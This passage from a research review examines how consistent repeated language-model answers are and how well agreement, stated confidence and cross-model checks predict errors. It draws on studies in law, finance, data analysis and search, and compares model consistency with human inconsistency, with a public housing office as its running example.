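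In all three subject groups, combining agreement and stated confidence over two runs did better than using either signal alone over eight. This is probably partly because two runs can only agree or disagree, which leaves most answers tied until stated confidence separates them. Law was much harder than the other subjects. Agreement was the better signal there, but even both signals combined over eight runs ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 68 per cent of the time.

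*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measures how often someone who accepts every high-agreement answer would accept a wrong one. Members of a graduate computing course collected 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, running each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80 per cent agreement in 77 per cent of cases. Of those high-agreement answers, 48 per cent were wrong. On the same questions, 36 per cent of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini's high-agreement answers were wrong.

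GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and does not reason at length before answering. Ding's smaller check on newer Claude models ran 48 questions ten times each. Among answers with at least 80 per cent agreement, 20 per cent were wrong for Sonnet 4.6 and 36 per cent for Opus 4.7, although Opus is the larger model and its answers agreed more often. An office therefore can't reuse an agreement threshold for another model without retesting it.

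Some of this agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the four options, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content as before in only 56 per cent of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's in 35 per cent. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. If the housing office always lists the landlord before the tenant in its question, any bias from that order will affect all ten identical runs.

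### Long texts and agents

*IUQ* (2026) refines the method of scoring each claim in a long text by how many runs support it. It adjusts each score for unfaithful claims earlier in the text, because the model builds on what it has already written.

In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) gave more than 50 models tasks such as multiplying large matrices, where software can check every element of the output. When 15 per cent of the earlier elements were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. The models' confidence signals were also poor at locating errors within an output. For many models, the AUROC for single elements was between 0.45 and 0.7, though the signals ranked whole lines better. Reasoning increased the share of correct elements by 78 per cent but reduced the AUROC by 23 per cent. The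 study mainly used word probabilities and stated confidence, so it is only indirect evidence on whether disagreement between repeated outputs predicts error.

*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested 12 models that read images. On long, open-ended answers, measures that compare the meanings of repeated outputs had the highest AUROC, while the models' stated confidence was close to chance.

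*Last Step Matters* (2026) tested uncertainty measures on long agent tasks in 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and found that the measures had limited power to predict failure until the task was nearly over. By then the agent may already have changed a record or sent a message.

### Stable errors

The largest gap in this evidence concerns stable errors, the wrong answers that a model gives in all or nearly all runs. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls them "stubborn hallucinations", as opposed to "transient" ones that change from run to run. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found that models can have the correct information and still give a false answer with high certainty, so stable errors do not always come from missing knowledge.

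Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested several signals separately on stable and varying errors. They counted an error as stable if a greedy answer and 15 sampled answers all had the same wrong meaning. The table gives the range of AUROC values across four models and two sets of factual questions.

| Signal | Varying errors | Stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
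| Word probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's rating of its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, with a probe of a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy fails almost by definition, because a stable error has an entropy of zero. No right answer can have a lower entropy, and right answers that vary even slightly are rated more uncertain than the error. The probes, which are small classifiers trained to recognise errors from a model's internal activity, did better when trained on one set of questions and tested on the other. However, they need access to the model's internals, which users of commercial services don't have.

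Tan and colleagues also compared nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but the number of stable errors stayed level or rose slightly, so stable errors made up a larger share of the total. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found that the trend depends on difficulty. They split each model's error into a consistent part (bias) and a part that changes between samples (variance). As Qwen3 models grew, errors on easy questions became more consistent, while errors on the hardest questions tended to become less consistent, though this second trend was noisy. Variance also made up more of the error when models reasoned for longer. The worked examples supplied with each question also changed between samples, so not all of this variance is run-to-run variation. Tan and colleagues used short factual questions, which may explain why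 stable errors were so persistent in their tests.

Ding's figures give a rough idea of how common stable errors are. GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong in 52 per cent of the GPQA cases, and about seven in ten of those wrong answers had at least 80 per cent agreement. For GPT-4.1 mini, that share was a little under half.

Such estimates depend on the answer key, and a model may fail a question every time because the key is wrong. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. In three sets drawn from public exercises, they traced 148 of 152 cases to a faulty question, answer key or grader, and the other four to the model.

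Their corrected results allow a better estimate of the share of errors that are stable, meaning that the model repeats the same wrong answer. On 116 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written problems, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 78.7 per cent of attempts and solved 91.4 per cent of the questions at least once in four attempts. The 8.6 per cent of questions it failed every time account for about 40 per cent of its wrong answers. The equivalent figure for Claude Fable 5 is about 67 per cent. The four wrong answers to a question may differ, so the true share of stable errors is probably lower. A reviewer who relied on repetition alone could still miss a substantial share of current models' errors.

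*Confidently Wrong* (2026), which argues for compiled rules instead of language models, describes a case closer to office work. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were each asked three times whether a 59-year-old veteran met a set of eligibility rules, and both wrongly answered no every time, while GPT-5.4 was right in all three runs. Three identical answers are weak evidence of stability, since they are compatible with a model giving a different answer up to 63 per cent of the time. An update can also change a model's answers. On another set of rules, Opus 4.6's accuracy rose from 89.7 per cent in March to 98.5 per cent in April under the same model name.

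### Asking a second model

A second model may expose errors that the first repeats. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) found that existing methods already came close to the best performance possible from one model's repeated answers, and that adding a second model as a verifier improved it. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined the 5 per cent of answers with the least variation, where repetition gives almost no sign of error, and found that disagreement with other models was still significantly higher for the wrong answers. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measured how improbable one model's answer was under another. On MMLU, this predicted correctness better than the first model's own entropy in 12 of 15 model pairs.

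How much a second model helps depends on how many errors it shares with the first. Published estimates of this overlap appear to conflict. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6 per cent of a Qwen model's stable errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

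These percentages measure different things, because the Colombian figure leaves out every case where the second model is right. If a second model correctly answers half of the questions the first model got wrong, and chooses the same wrong option on 87 per cent of the rest, it repeats about 44 per cent of the first model's errors. Multiple-choice questions also have few wrong options, so some matches happen by chance. Ding allowed for this by estimating how often two models would match given each one's preferences among the answer letters. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same option in 10 of 14 cases (71 per cent), against an expected 38 per cent.

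Choosing a model from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept the same false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 20 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4 per cent. With a correlation of 0.36, the figure is 9.8 per cent, and reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it only to 8.2. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 brings it down to 4.2 per cent, so accuracy matters more than difference.

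Pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors when Gorbett and colleagues used two kinds of probe to read judgements from the internal activity of 15 open models. With one kind, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With the other, shared errors were slightly more common across families, at 8.9 per cent compared with 8.4 per cent within them. Shared errors also seem unlikely to disappear as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors.

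Adding more models soon brings little benefit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on the same 5.1 per cent of items. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on the same 5.2 per cent of problems in a mathematics test, more than twice the share that the correlations between pairs of models would predict. For graduate-level science questions without answer options, the share was 12.7 per cent.

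It matters whether the models' answers are used to vote or only to flag possible errors. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, below the 90.5 per cent of the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so at least one other model disagreed with the best one on at least 83 per cent of its errors. A reviewer could treat that disagreement as a reason to check the answer. With 15 models, however, at least one will often disagree with a right answer too, and the reviewer would have to check those cases as well.

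Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. They give both models a claim and its opposite in separate prompts, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. A housing office could do the same with "the tenant reported the leak within a week" and "the tenant took more than a week to report the leak". The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

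### Rival signals and their costs

*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that semantic entropy takes 11 times as much computation as a single answer when it uses ten samples, and six times as much when it uses five. In Ding's data, a rule that stopped once the answers had converged used 60 per cent fewer runs on average, with the same error rate.

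Stated confidence takes almost no extra computation to collect, but it is unstable. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, a verbal label, and a choice between answering and passing. The results barely correlated. Of 15,000 numerical ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the models passed on more than a quarter of those same questions when a wrong answer carried a penalty. On 842 questions with all the signals, agreement across ten runs was twice as good as stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, offers a possible explanation. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether a model would later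 commit to its answer or abstain than at predicting whether the answer was right, and reasoning models showed the same pattern.

Del and colleagues' results are more favourable to stated confidence, perhaps because their models were larger and reasoned before answering. The method of comparison may also matter, because *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the choice of measurement can reverse the ranking of stated confidence and word probabilities even when the answers are the same.

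A single run is enough to obtain word probabilities if the provider discloses them. Amit and colleagues found that these probabilities consistently outperformed stated confidence on long outputs, but they also reflect uncertainty about phrasing. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) tested the model Gemma-7B on five question sets, and semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.84. Entropy calculated from the probabilities of the sampled texts, without grouping them by meaning, came close on four sets but fell to 0.68 on biomedical questions, where semantic entropy scored 0.84.

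Unlike comparing runs, checking against sources uses evidence from outside the model, so it can expose an error that the model repeats across runs. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends layered safeguards that include both semantic entropy and answers composed from a pre-approved set of documents. A source check usually gives a verdict on each claim instead of a score for ranking answers, so it is hard to include in the comparisons above. The time a check takes depends on the documents. In the housing case, opening the tenant's email takes less time than reading five summaries. For a claim with no accessible source, disagreement between runs may be the only warning.

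### Disagreement created by the scoring method

Some of the instability measured in benchmarks comes from the software that grades the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in 12 wordings. When grading used only the probabilities the model gave to the listed options, Gemma-2's accuracy on a science test appeared to range from 25 to 90 per cent across the wordings, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged the meaning of the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. A well-designed rule-based grader could be just as steady. On mathematics problems, one that recognised equivalent expressions gave results similar to those of the language model grader.

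Hua and colleagues used greedy decoding and varied the wording of the prompts, so they did not measure run-to-run variation. But the same grading fault would affect repeated runs. If a grader accepts "17 days" and rejects "seventeen days", a model that alternates between them will look inconsistent even though it is right every time.

Their results still show some instability that is not an artefact. Human annotators also judged answers to 50 questions from each of the six benchmarks, and for 27 per cent of the questions the answer was right under some wordings and wrong under others. On GPQA the share was 48 per cent. Average accuracy can stay almost constant because gains on some questions offset losses on others, but the changes still matter to a person whose case depends on one of those answers.

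Anyone who measures variation should compare the meanings of outputs, check a sample of the comparisons by hand and keep the original outputs. Chen's initial grader looked for the first letter of each answer, so it mis-scored models that gave long answers, in one case by 26 percentage points. He had stored the outputs, so he could grade them again without paying for new runs.

### Tasks without one right answer

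Most of these benchmarks accept one answer per question. But a good summary of a complaint can take many forms, and whether a delay was excessive is a matter of judgement. Without an answer key to separate right from wrong, an AUROC has no clear meaning for such tasks.

In a study of content moderation, *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) found a correlation of −0.04 between a model's confidence and the extent to which human raters disagreed about comments. The model was often most confident about sarcastic or coded comments that divided the raters. Splitting the judgement into smaller questions and measuring the spread of the answers gave a correlation of 0.60. This spread predicts where people will disagree, but it does not show which of them is right.

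Benchmarks also mix easy and hard questions, so a signal may look more useful on them than it is at work. A model tends to answer easy questions correctly and consistently, so part of a high AUROC comes from telling easy questions from hard ones. If an office uses a model only for complaints of similar difficulty, the signal will be less able to separate correct answers from wrong ones. The office can check how well it still does so by testing it on past cases whose outcomes the office has already established from the documents.

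## Repeated-run studies in law, finance, data analysis and search

Most benchmark questions have one short answer, but a lawyer's memo, an analyst's estimate or an adviser's recommendation can take many acceptable forms. Researchers who run such tasks repeatedly often report that outputs vary most when the task requires the most judgement. However, they use different rules for deciding whether two outputs count as the same, and a strict rule can make a reliable system look inconsistent.

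### Legal questions

In the study with the most runs per task, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 each did every legal task 1,000 times, under settings meant to make their outputs as consistent as possible. The researcher summarised the results in *Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025). The full study is probably Or Cohen-Sasson's *Stochastic Justice: Legal Inconsistency by Human and AI* (2025), which Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, mentions as a recent article on inconsistency.

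Two outputs counted as consistent if their reasoning and outcome had the same meaning, so "No" matched "Unenforceable". The table gives the range of consistency across the four models. The complex tasks had more and longer subtasks than the simple ones.

| Type of task | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (multiple choice) | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Analysis (applying the law to new facts) | 62–92% | 17–61% |
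| Research (finding and citing authorities) | 21–75% | below 26% |

The number of subtasks could explain much of the fall from simple to complex analysis. If a model handles each part the same way 92 per cent of the time, and the parts vary independently, all parts of a six-part task will match only 61 per cent of the time (0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61). The longer memo then looks much less stable even though no part of it is harder. The rule may also be too strict for research tasks, since two memos can correctly cite different cases to support the same advice.

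The study also covers few tasks. The 12,000 tests in the article's title are twelve sets of 1,000 runs, so the percentages are precise for those tasks but are weak evidence about other contracts or other areas of law.

Some of the instability is still real. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested language models on 500 difficult legal questions and found that they sometimes switched the winning party between runs, even at temperature zero. Such a switch counts as a different conclusion under any matching rule. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that models also reached very different conclusions about the meaning of legal text when the format of the question changed, and that their answers had only a weak to moderate correlation with human judgements. However, that experiment tested the effect of changing the question, not variation between identical runs.

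GPT-4.1, one of the four models, repeated many wrong answers in Ding's tests, so near-perfect consistency on multiple-choice questions does not show that the models know the law either.

### Identical text in financial work

Banks may have to show an examiner, months later, how they arrived at a figure or statement. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, therefore counted two outputs as matching only if every character was the same. They ran five models on three tasks at temperatures of 0 and 0.2, with 16 runs of each combination. The models answered questions using the annual reports of three American banks, wrote client messages with set fields and a fixed disclaimer, and turned plain-English requests into database queries. The table shows the share of identical outputs at each temperature.

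| Model | Questions on reports (0 / 0.2) | Client messages (0 / 0.2) | Database queries (0 / 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% / 56% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% / 88% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% / 56% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% / 25% | 88% / 88% | 100% / 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 13% / 13% | 13% / 13% | 13% / 31% |

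Khatchadourian and Franco use these results to sort models into three tiers. Tier 1 models give the same output every time at temperature zero, and they recommend these for all regulated tasks. Tier 2 models do so more than half the time, and they recommend these for structured tasks such as database queries. They put the rest in Tier 3, which they call non-compliant. They conclude that small models suit regulated work better than large ones.

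The evidence for a link with size is thin. Only one of the five models has more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and that model, GPT-OSS 120B, also differs from the small ones because it uses expert routing and reasons before it answers. Khatchadourian and Franco suggest that inconsistency at this scale is inherent in the architecture, yet the Qwen model that Thinking Machines made fully repeatable has 235 billion parameters. With only sixteen runs, even a perfect score has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 81 to 100 per cent, and GPT-OSS's apparent improvement on database queries at the higher temperature could easily be due to chance.

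The tiers also don't measure accuracy, as Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge. A small model that gives the same wrong revenue figure every time would be in Tier 1, while a larger one that gives the right figure in sixteen different sentences would be in Tier 3. They did define a measure that ignores wording and counts a difference only when the cited documents change or a number changes by more than 5 per cent. That measure is closer to what a bank's reviewer needs, but the tiers are based on whether the text is identical.

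For three of the five models, the client messages were as stable as database queries, which fits poorly with the idea that open-ended writing varies most. The messages probably varied little because they had set fields and a fixed disclaimer.

### Small choices in a data analysis

In data analysis the outputs are numbers, so wording matters less. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models to study reappointments to public bodies in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to write code to combine twelve yearly files, identify people reappointed to the same position, calculate reappointment rates, fit a regression and draw a chart. The regression tested whether organisations that make more appointments reappoint a larger share of people. Cui and Alexander ran each model ten times with each combination of two prompt styles and four temperatures,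 for a total of 480 runs. They counted results as the same only if identical after rounding.

Runs with identical settings often produced different numbers, even at temperature zero. The estimated regression slope varied in both size and sign. The estimates fell into distinct clusters, which suggests that the models were processing the data in a handful of different ways. Much of the difference arose early, when the code sorted records, handled missing values or selected files. For example, if two records for one person are tied in the sorting order, the way the code breaks the tie can determine which counts as the original appointment and which as the reappointment.

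The slope changed sign between runs, but this usually did not reverse the finding. Analysts divide the slope by its standard error to get a t-statistic, and by convention treat a relationship as statistically significant if the result is above about 2 or below about −2. Most runs gave a value near zero, as did the human analysis that Cui and Alexander used for comparison, so they supported the same conclusion, that the data show no clear relationship. A few runs crossed the threshold and could have led to the opposite conclusion, and someone who saw only one of those runs would have had no reason to doubt it.

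Prompts that asked for everything at once and prompts that split the work into five steps had different weaknesses. All the runs above the threshold came from single prompts, but splitting the work led to more failures because later steps could not run once an earlier one had failed. Gemini Flash 3 finished every run with a single prompt but none with separate steps, where it mishandled a file's location at the second step every time. This error is stable but easy to notice, because the program stops.

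These results complicate National Law Review's advice that lawyers break long queries into short ones. The advice suits independent subtasks, such as deciding whether a clause is valid and which court would hear the dispute. In the New Brunswick analysis, each step used the previous step's output, so a mistake at step two spoiled every later step.

### Investment advice and the client's own answer

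Repeating a request may show little variation when the larger uncertainty is in what the user typed. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It used 800 real households from an American survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers. The models received each household's age, education, income and wealth as of 2007, along with either the 2007 or the 2009 answer, and recommended what percentage of its savings the household should put in stocks.

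Bakshi and colleagues sent the same prompt twice for 200 of the households. The recommendation changed between runs by an average of 0.6 points for the most consistent model and 4.2 points for the least consistent. When the risk answer changed, the recommendation moved by 24 to 35 points. Setting the temperature to zero made no detectable difference to the effect of the risk answer, and three rewritten prompts changed that effect only slightly.

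In the survey, 41 per cent of households gave a different answer two years later. Some had probably changed their minds because the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews, but the average answer hardly changed. In a separate laboratory study with no crisis in between, about a third of people changed their answer by at least two points on a 0-to-10 scale after six months.

How far should advice follow such an unsteady answer? Bakshi and colleagues use a standard correction from psychological testing, which estimates a client's underlying attitude as

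t̂ = m + λ(x − m), with λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²).

Here x is the client's answer and m is the answer predicted from the client's age, wealth and other facts. ρ is the correlation between people's first and second answers, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that those facts explain. In the survey ρ is 0.47 and R² is 0.21, so λ is 0.26/0.79, or 0.33. If the facts predict level 2 and the client chooses level 3, the best estimate is 2.33. If the client chooses level 2 next time, the estimate falls by a third of a level, so the advice should change by about a third as much as it would for a real change of one level.

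This correction would make the swings 2.4 to 3.3 times smaller. The calculation assumes that a model's behaviour when told the answer is very reliable reflects its standard for how attitude should affect a portfolio. It tests whether the advice is proportionate to the evidence, but cannot show which portfolio is best.

A warning in the prompt that the answer is unreliable made some models' advice more stable, but it also raised the recommended share of stocks from 4 to 22 per cent for clients who had said they would take no risk. A clarifying question worked better. In a scripted test where the client then corrected a mistaken answer, the question cut the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the advice still changed when the client confirmed a real change of mind.

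### Search results that change

Search systems add another source of variation because they collect new material for each answer. According to Martinez, the system decides whether to search, fetches pages, ranks them, and writes an answer from those near the top. The results can change at any stage and depend on the date, the user's location and the wording of the query.

One study in Martinez's survey, by Schulte and colleagues, followed four AI search engines for 45 days and compared the sources cited in answers to repeated queries. It measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of sources that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in either. The average was between about 0.34 and 0.42, so two answers that cite ten sources each would share five or six (5/15 is 0.33 and 6/14 is 0.43). The overlap was similar for queries repeated within 24 hours, so changes to the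 web over the 45 days explain little of the difference between answers.

Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, studied why Reddit Answers gives different answers to the same question. The service searches Reddit discussions, chooses comments from them and combines these into one text. The researchers derived 10,000 queries from real posts in 20 communities that offer advice or support, and submitted the whole set three times in succession. Most of the variation came from retrieving different discussions, and less came from the choice of comments or the writing. Lowering the temperature of the model that writes the answer would therefore leave most of the variation in place.

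Other features of the answers were systematic. The system was much more likely to select comments that were already prominent, and it tended to select formal, directive language over accounts of personal experience. It then removed much of the remaining first-person language when it rewrote the comments. A user who repeats a question about living with a diagnosis may see different discussions each time but still miss less prominent comments and personal accounts.

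Two runs can cite different sources and still give the same answer, since two pages can state the same rule. But a reviewer who has checked the citations from one run has not checked those from the next. Martinez reports a 2023 test of four engines in which about a quarter of citations did not support the statement beside them.

Keeping the documents fixed makes answers more repeatable. Khatchadourian and Franco used a closed collection of reports and strict rules for ordering the retrieved passages. The two smallest models then gave identical answers in all 16 runs at temperature zero. In the researchers' earlier attempts, changes in passage order alone had varied the output even at that temperature.

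### Does judgement cause the variation?

Extracting information from documents offers a more direct test, because one document can raise several kinds of question. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, Siebers and Frantz (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3, ChatGPT-5.1 and Gemini Flash 3 a published paper on a simulation of shop staff and asked them 44 questions about how the paper used data. Siebers and Frantz sorted the questions by the kind of thinking required and measured how similar the models' answers were, on a scale where 1 means closest in content.

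| Type of question | Number of questions | Average similarity between models |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 1 | 0.96 |
| Descriptive ("what", "which") | 23 | 0.67 |
| Yes or no | 2 | 0.53 |
| Explanatory ("why") | 13 | 0.47 |
| Evaluative (judging the paper as a whole) | 5 | 0.46 |

These figures compare different models. Siebers and Frantz also ran DeepSeek eight times on the same prompt. The gap between descriptive and explanatory questions was 0.20 across those runs, almost the same as the 0.19 between models. So the kind of question seems to affect repeated runs of one model in much the same way as it affects comparisons between models.

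The results for the yes-or-no questions cast doubt on what the scores mean. These questions allow only two conclusions, yet their answers were less alike than the answers to descriptive questions, probably because many of them also asked for an explanation. Two models could both answer yes and then give different details. The scores are cosine similarities, which compare the topics of two texts, and Siebers and Frantz warn that a low value need not indicate disagreement. Hoche and colleagues' tests of sentence encoders showed that a high value need not indicate agreement either. A single factual question also cannot establish how similar answers to factual questions are in general.

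Output length is a further complication, as it was for the complex legal tasks. Tasks that require a hard decision but only a short output can help show whether judgement itself produces variation.

Answers varied more on some judgement tasks than on others. Models sometimes changed their choice from run to run when picking the winner of a difficult legal dispute, but their repeated recommendations for the share of savings to invest in stocks differed by only a few percentage points. The measure partly explains this, because Bakshi and colleagues recorded the distance between two recommendations. Answers of 58 and 60 per cent therefore counted as close, while an exact-match rule would have counted them as different. But a gap of a few points is also small in practice. The models were probably steady because they relied so heavily on the stated risk answer, which left little to decide, whereas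 a difficult legal dispute may have two outcomes that are almost equally likely under the model's probabilities.

Models can also be unreliable on simple tasks with one right answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes a test of such tasks that Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026. The test has 544 prompts in families of four, each made up of close variants of one easy task. One prompt shows a picture with coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

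Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered between 96 and 98 per cent of prompts correctly on a single attempt. On average, they succeeded on every repeated run and variant in 85.8 per cent of prompt families, and each succeeded at least once in every family. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on the strict measure, which requires success every time, at 92.4 per cent. The weakest of the 18 scored below 20 per cent. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get four independent attempts all right only 89 per cent of the time.

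The exam does not isolate run-to-run variation, because its strict score also falls when a model fails on one variant every time. Its designers also kept only original tasks that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once in four attempts, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for easy tasks in general. Still, 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did with text or symbols. An office that asks a model to read a ticked box on a scanned form should not assume the answer will be stable just because the task needs no judgement.

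The evidence therefore suggests that long outputs with many separate parts will nearly always differ somewhere, and that the conclusion is most likely to change when the alternatives are closely balanced or the system has collected different material. It does not support the broader claim that judgement varies most. An office can score one set of its own outputs under several matching rules to learn how much of the variation is due to the rule. Among ten summaries of a complaint, for example, no two might have identical text, six might blame the same party for the same reasons, and nine might blame the same party. All three counts would be correct, but only the last two would help a caseworker decide whom to hold responsible.

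### Comparison with people

How much a model's inconsistency matters depends partly on how inconsistent people are. National Law Review argues that human inconsistency follows recognisable patterns linked to physical and psychological factors such as tiredness and mood, but that a model's is random noise with no discernible trigger.

The contrast is too sharp. A random draw may decide which route a model takes, but the routes can form a pattern. In the New Brunswick data, the estimates fell into clusters that Cui and Alexander could relate to particular choices in preparing the data. The format of a legal question also shifts models' conclusions. Not all of the 41 per cent of households who changed their answer about risk had an identifiable reason.

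Models are steadier than people in some respects. Eric Posner, a law professor, and his collaborators compared human and AI judges on a war crimes case with either a sympathetic or an unsympathetic defendant. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the defendant's personal qualities influenced the human judges slightly and the models not at all. Whether that makes the models better judges depends on whether sympathy should count. The experiment shows that the models treated two versions of a case alike, but it doesn't show whether they would give the same answer every time to one version.

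Many comparisons mix up two kinds of human inconsistency. Different professionals may disagree about a case, and one professional may decide the same case differently on another day. Repeated runs of one model resemble the same person deciding again without memory of the first decision. Most of the human evidence in these studies concerns disagreement between people, which is more like disagreement between different models.

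In sentencing, a study cited by National Law Review found that the average sentences of two typical American judges differed by about 17 per cent, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87. In data analysis, Cui and Alexander point to 29 research teams who used the same data to examine whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Most of the models in the New Brunswick task produced a narrower split in conclusions, but the comparison favours them because their instructions prescribed the regression, while the red-card teams had to choose their own methods.

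Siebers and Frantz compared the models' answers with those of a person who had completed the same questionnaire. The average similarity was 0.50 between the person and a model and 0.59 between two models, although the first figure excludes the five evaluative questions. Part of the gap is due to style, as the person wrote more briefly and informally. When asked about the purpose of the simulation, the person answered "prediction", while DeepSeek answered "explanation and description" and supported this with quotations from the paper. Siebers and Frantz preferred DeepSeek's answer.

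Bakshi and colleagues cite a study by Rumpf and colleagues in which a language model's financial advice was about three times as sensitive to a client's stated appetite for risk as the advice of professional and lay human advisers. A client who states a different appetite on another day would therefore get steadier advice from a person. But other research cited by Bakshi and colleagues found that human advisers often recommend similar portfolios to clients with different profiles, which makes their advice consistent but ignores what the client wants.

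None of these studies had the same professionals repeat the same work. A housing office that wanted to compare a model's consistency with that of its caseworkers would have to give the caseworkers the same set of old complaints twice, far enough apart for them to have forgotten their first summaries. It would also have to judge their summaries by the same matching rule as the model's.

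## Displays that show several answers, and studies of people using them

A caseworker who reads 250 words a minute needs twelve minutes to read ten 300-word summaries of one complaint, and might not reach the one that blames the wrong party until the ninth. An agreement rate would show that the summaries differ, but not where. Designers have tried several ways of arranging the answers so that people can find the differences.

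Without such a display, people improvise. Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, interviewed eight people who work with language models. Many pasted outputs into spreadsheets, and one company founder printed a thousand and read them all. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed a researcher who had once recruited her husband and a student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand. But when Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2023), in *RELIC*, watched five people look up facts with OpenAI's standard test page, none generated more than five answers to a question. One said that, given ten answers, they would read three at random.

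### Full answers, with matching passages coloured

The simplest display prints every answer in full, in a list or a grid, but readers have to remember earlier answers while they read later ones. Gero and colleagues added colour to a grid in three ways. One view colours long strings of words that several answers share, and another colours the five most distinctive words in each answer. The third uses Positional Diction Clustering, an algorithm that gives sentences from different answers the same colour if they have similar wording and come at a similar point in the text.

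The algorithm starts with every sentence in its own group. It scores each pair of sentences by how many words they share, relative to their combined length, and goes through the pairs from most to least similar. It merges the two sentences' groups if the sentences are close enough in wording and position, and if at least 70 per cent of the sentences in the merged group would come from different answers. A sentence that isn't similar to any other stays on its own and gets no colour.

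Readers can also see the groups as an interleaved list, which breaks up the answers and puts the sentences of each group one below another. Any word that matches the word in the same position on the line above appears in grey.

If one summary says "The landlord waited seventeen days before acting" and another says "The tenant waited seventeen days before acting", the two sentences would probably get the same colour because they share six of their seven words. In the grid, this could hide the contradiction. One participant in Gero and colleagues' user study said that they stopped reading a sentence once its colour showed that they had already seen a similar one. In the interleaved list, "tenant" would be the only word in the lower sentence that was not grey. But that list takes sentences out of context, and a participant looking for ways that two trademarks could be confused found that she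 needed the context to understand the sentences.

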